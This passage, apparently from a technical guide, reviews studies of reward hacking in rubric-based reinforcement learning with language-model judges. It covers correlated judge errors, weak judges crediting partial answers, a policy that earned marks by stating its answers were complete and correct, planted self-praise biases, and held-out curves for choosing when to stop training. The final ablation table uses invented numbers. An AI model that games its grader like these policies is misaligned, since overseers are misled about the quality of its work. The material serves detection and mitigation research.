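|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the gold-standard judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Stayed low or collapsed |
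| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the gold-standard judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |

If the training reward rises while a held-out judge's score falls, the policy is probably exploiting the reward. If both rise, the policy may have improved or may have found a weakness that both judges share. The evaluators in this study were not very independent, since the training judges had learned from the gold-standard judge and GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as the gold-standard judge. A person would have noticed the refusals by reading twenty outputs.

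### How independent judges are

Choosing a judge from another company does not ensure that its errors will be independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared judges' errors on the same pairs of responses and found an average correlation of 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and specialised decision models.

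If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For a panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, ρ was 0.56, so the three judges were worth about 1.4. Counting every vote as separate evidence therefore overstates certainty. In repeated samples of 100 response pairs graded by ten judges (five open models with two prompts each), this mistake produced a significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

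The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right on 66% of pairs, compared with 92% for the panel of three. A judge with independent errors is useful only if it is also accurate. Before choosing a held-out judge, a developer can measure its accuracy and error correlation on the human-labelled responses from the first step.

A judge's error rates also depend on whose answers it grades. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because they pass wrong answers that they would have given too, and underrate stronger ones. People therefore need to label a sample from each trained policy, not just from the starting model. If a judge passes a share m of a policy's answers, and the labels show that it passes a share s of the correct ones and f of the wrong ones,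 the true share of correct answers is

(m − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a judge passes 70% of answers before training and 80% after. If, before training, it passed 90% of correct answers (s = 0.9) and 20% of incorrect ones (f = 0.2), then 71% of the answers were correct. If training raises f to 0.6 because the policy has learned to sound convincing, and s stays the same, only 67% are correct afterwards. Using the old error rates in the formula would put that share at 86%.

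### Weak judges, strong judges and incomplete rubrics

A rubric score can rise without the answers improving, either because the judge applies the rubric wrongly or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses with the same rubrics.

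Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members. They also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, which has rubrics written by doctors.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
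| New credits the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293, at step 200 | 0.319, at step 350 |
| HealthBench score at the end | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The weak judge often credited responses that met only part of a criterion or covered the right topic without making the required point. The strong judge made these kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

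The panel may also have wrongly rejected some credits, because the strong judge was about as accurate as the panel's members when compared with human experts' labels. Each training run also had only one seed. HealthBench provides separate support for the main finding because its rubrics weren't used in training, although a language model still did the grading.

Using the strong judge did not solve the second problem. The panel preferred the medical policy trained with that judge over the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded accuracy or leaving something out.

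The size of this reversal depends partly on the prompt, which required the rubric-free judges to rank a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This favours the untrained model's shorter answers. That preference may well be right in medicine, but doctors' ratings of the same pairs would show whether they share it.

### Regrading answers that only claimed to be correct

The same judge can sometimes expose the fault if given better instructions. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on science questions, using a rubric and Qwen3-32B as the judge. One policy had first imitated answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and tried to maximise its score. During reinforcement learning, this policy increasingly described its answers as complete and correct instead of supplying the required content. In one case, it earned full marks for stating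 that it had given a derivation.

After 600 steps, a search for such phrases flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses. The researchers had Qwen3-32B grade these again, telling it to ignore claims of correctness and to quote the text that met each criterion. A program then removed credit where the quotation was missing or was only a heading. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and almost all of the drop came from the new instructions. In 41.2% of the original groups, all eight responses had received full marks, so the rubric score could no longer distinguish between them.

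Regrading lowered the average score of a second policy, which had first learned from the larger model's token probabilities on its own responses, only from 0.894 to 0.889. But the search had flagged just 1.7% of this policy's responses, so regrading them could have lowered the average by at most 0.017. This doesn't test whether the stricter prompt is fair to honest answers, which would require the judge to regrade a random sample of responses from both policies.

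On separate test questions, GPT-4o-mini graded every response strictly. The second training method still led, but only by 0.053 with 3-billion-parameter policies and 0.014 with 7-billion-parameter ones. The regrading clearly shows that the first policy had exploited its judge, but it does not reliably measure how much better the second method is.

### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which faults a judge has or when the policy finds them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built CHERRL, a test environment in which the researchers choose the fault. The reward is

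r = clean score + 0.5 · b,

where the clean score comes from an ordinary rubric judge and b is 1 if the response has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each feature on two datasets and logged the clean score separately.

In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. It exploited a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. The policy began exploiting features that were about equally common in good and bad answers by step 116, but took more than 450 steps for features whose odds of appearing in good answers were about half those in bad answers. A short pilot run can therefore miss a fault that ruins a longer run.

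The table shows the policies trained to follow instructions. IFBench checks instructions with programs, while Arena-Hard relies on a language-model judge.

| Training | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for a format | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The policy that learned to praise itself scored lowest on IFBench and highest on Arena-Hard, so a developer who tested only on Arena-Hard might have chosen it.

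### Plotting the reward against held-out quality

The fourth step is to repeat the held-out grading during training, since a single test at the end can't show whether the policy was once better. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this every 20 steps. They used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, as the held-out judge. On medical questions, both judges' scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy rose at first. The held-out score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same responses climbed to 72%.

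The two curves move in opposite directions, which is stronger evidence than the gap between them, because a gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. A judge that always scores ten points too low shifts its whole curve down, but this can't make the curve fall while the other rises. This reasoning fails if the held-out judge penalizes a style that the policy adopts during training, so the developer still has to read responses from before and after the held-out score peaks.

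As a remedy, Yang and colleagues leave out a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no single criterion always earns a reward. The table compares the full rubric with a version that drops about half the criteria. The training reward and the late score are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Questions and rubric | Training reward | Best held-out score | Late held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
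| Medical, full | 98.0 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical, half dropped | 97.6 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full | 94.8 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half dropped | 95.7 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The training rewards are nearly equal, so they can't be used to measure the difference in quality. On science questions, dropping criteria gives a lead of 7.0 points late in training but only 2.3 points at the peak. Stopping training at the right time would have preserved more quality than dropping criteria did.

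A workable rule is to save the policy at every evaluation and stop training once the held-out score has stayed more than two standard errors below its best value for two evaluations in a row. The developer then goes back to the best saved version and measures it on new prompts, because the highest of, say, thirty noisy scores is partly due to luck.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without using a judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end. But the difference measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't be used to detect that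 the rubric is incomplete.

### Reading an ablation table

The table below uses invented numbers for policies that answer questions like the one about moons. Each entry is a policy's lead, in percentage points, over a policy trained with a pass-fail judge, with a 95% interval from five paired seeds.

| Reward | Training judge | Held-out judge | People | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft judge | +6.0 ± 1.5 | +2.5 ± 1.4 | +2.2 ± 1.8 | +1.9 ± 1.2 |
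| Reranker | −3.1 ± 1.7 | +4.0 ± 1.6 | −5.2 ± 2.1 | −3.8 ± 1.5 |
| Gate with both | +1.2 ± 1.6 | +4.4 ± 1.5 | +0.3 ± 1.9 | +0.2 ± 1.3 |

The soft judge's lead exceeds the seed noise in every column. Style doesn't affect scores against an answer key, so the policy has probably improved, but only by about 2 points. The other 4 points of the lead measured by the training judge probably come from answers that suit that particular judge.

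The policy trained with the reranker also leads on the held-out judge's scores by more than the seed noise, yet it is clearly behind when graded by people or against the answer key. It may have learned to give confident, on-topic answers such as "two moons" where it once admitted uncertainty, and both the reranker and the held-out judge score such answers highly. Running more seeds would only measure this shared bias more precisely.

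The gate's lead of 4.4 points is the largest in the held-out column, but neither human judgments nor answer-key scores distinguish its policy from the baseline. Their intervals are consistent with a true gain of about one point or no gain. Until a larger human comparison settles the question, the sensible reading is that the gate changed the policy's style.

The table has twelve comparisons. If none of the rewards made a difference and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one interval excluded zero. A developer should therefore choose which column will decide whether the reward worked before training starts, and that column's values should not come from a judge.
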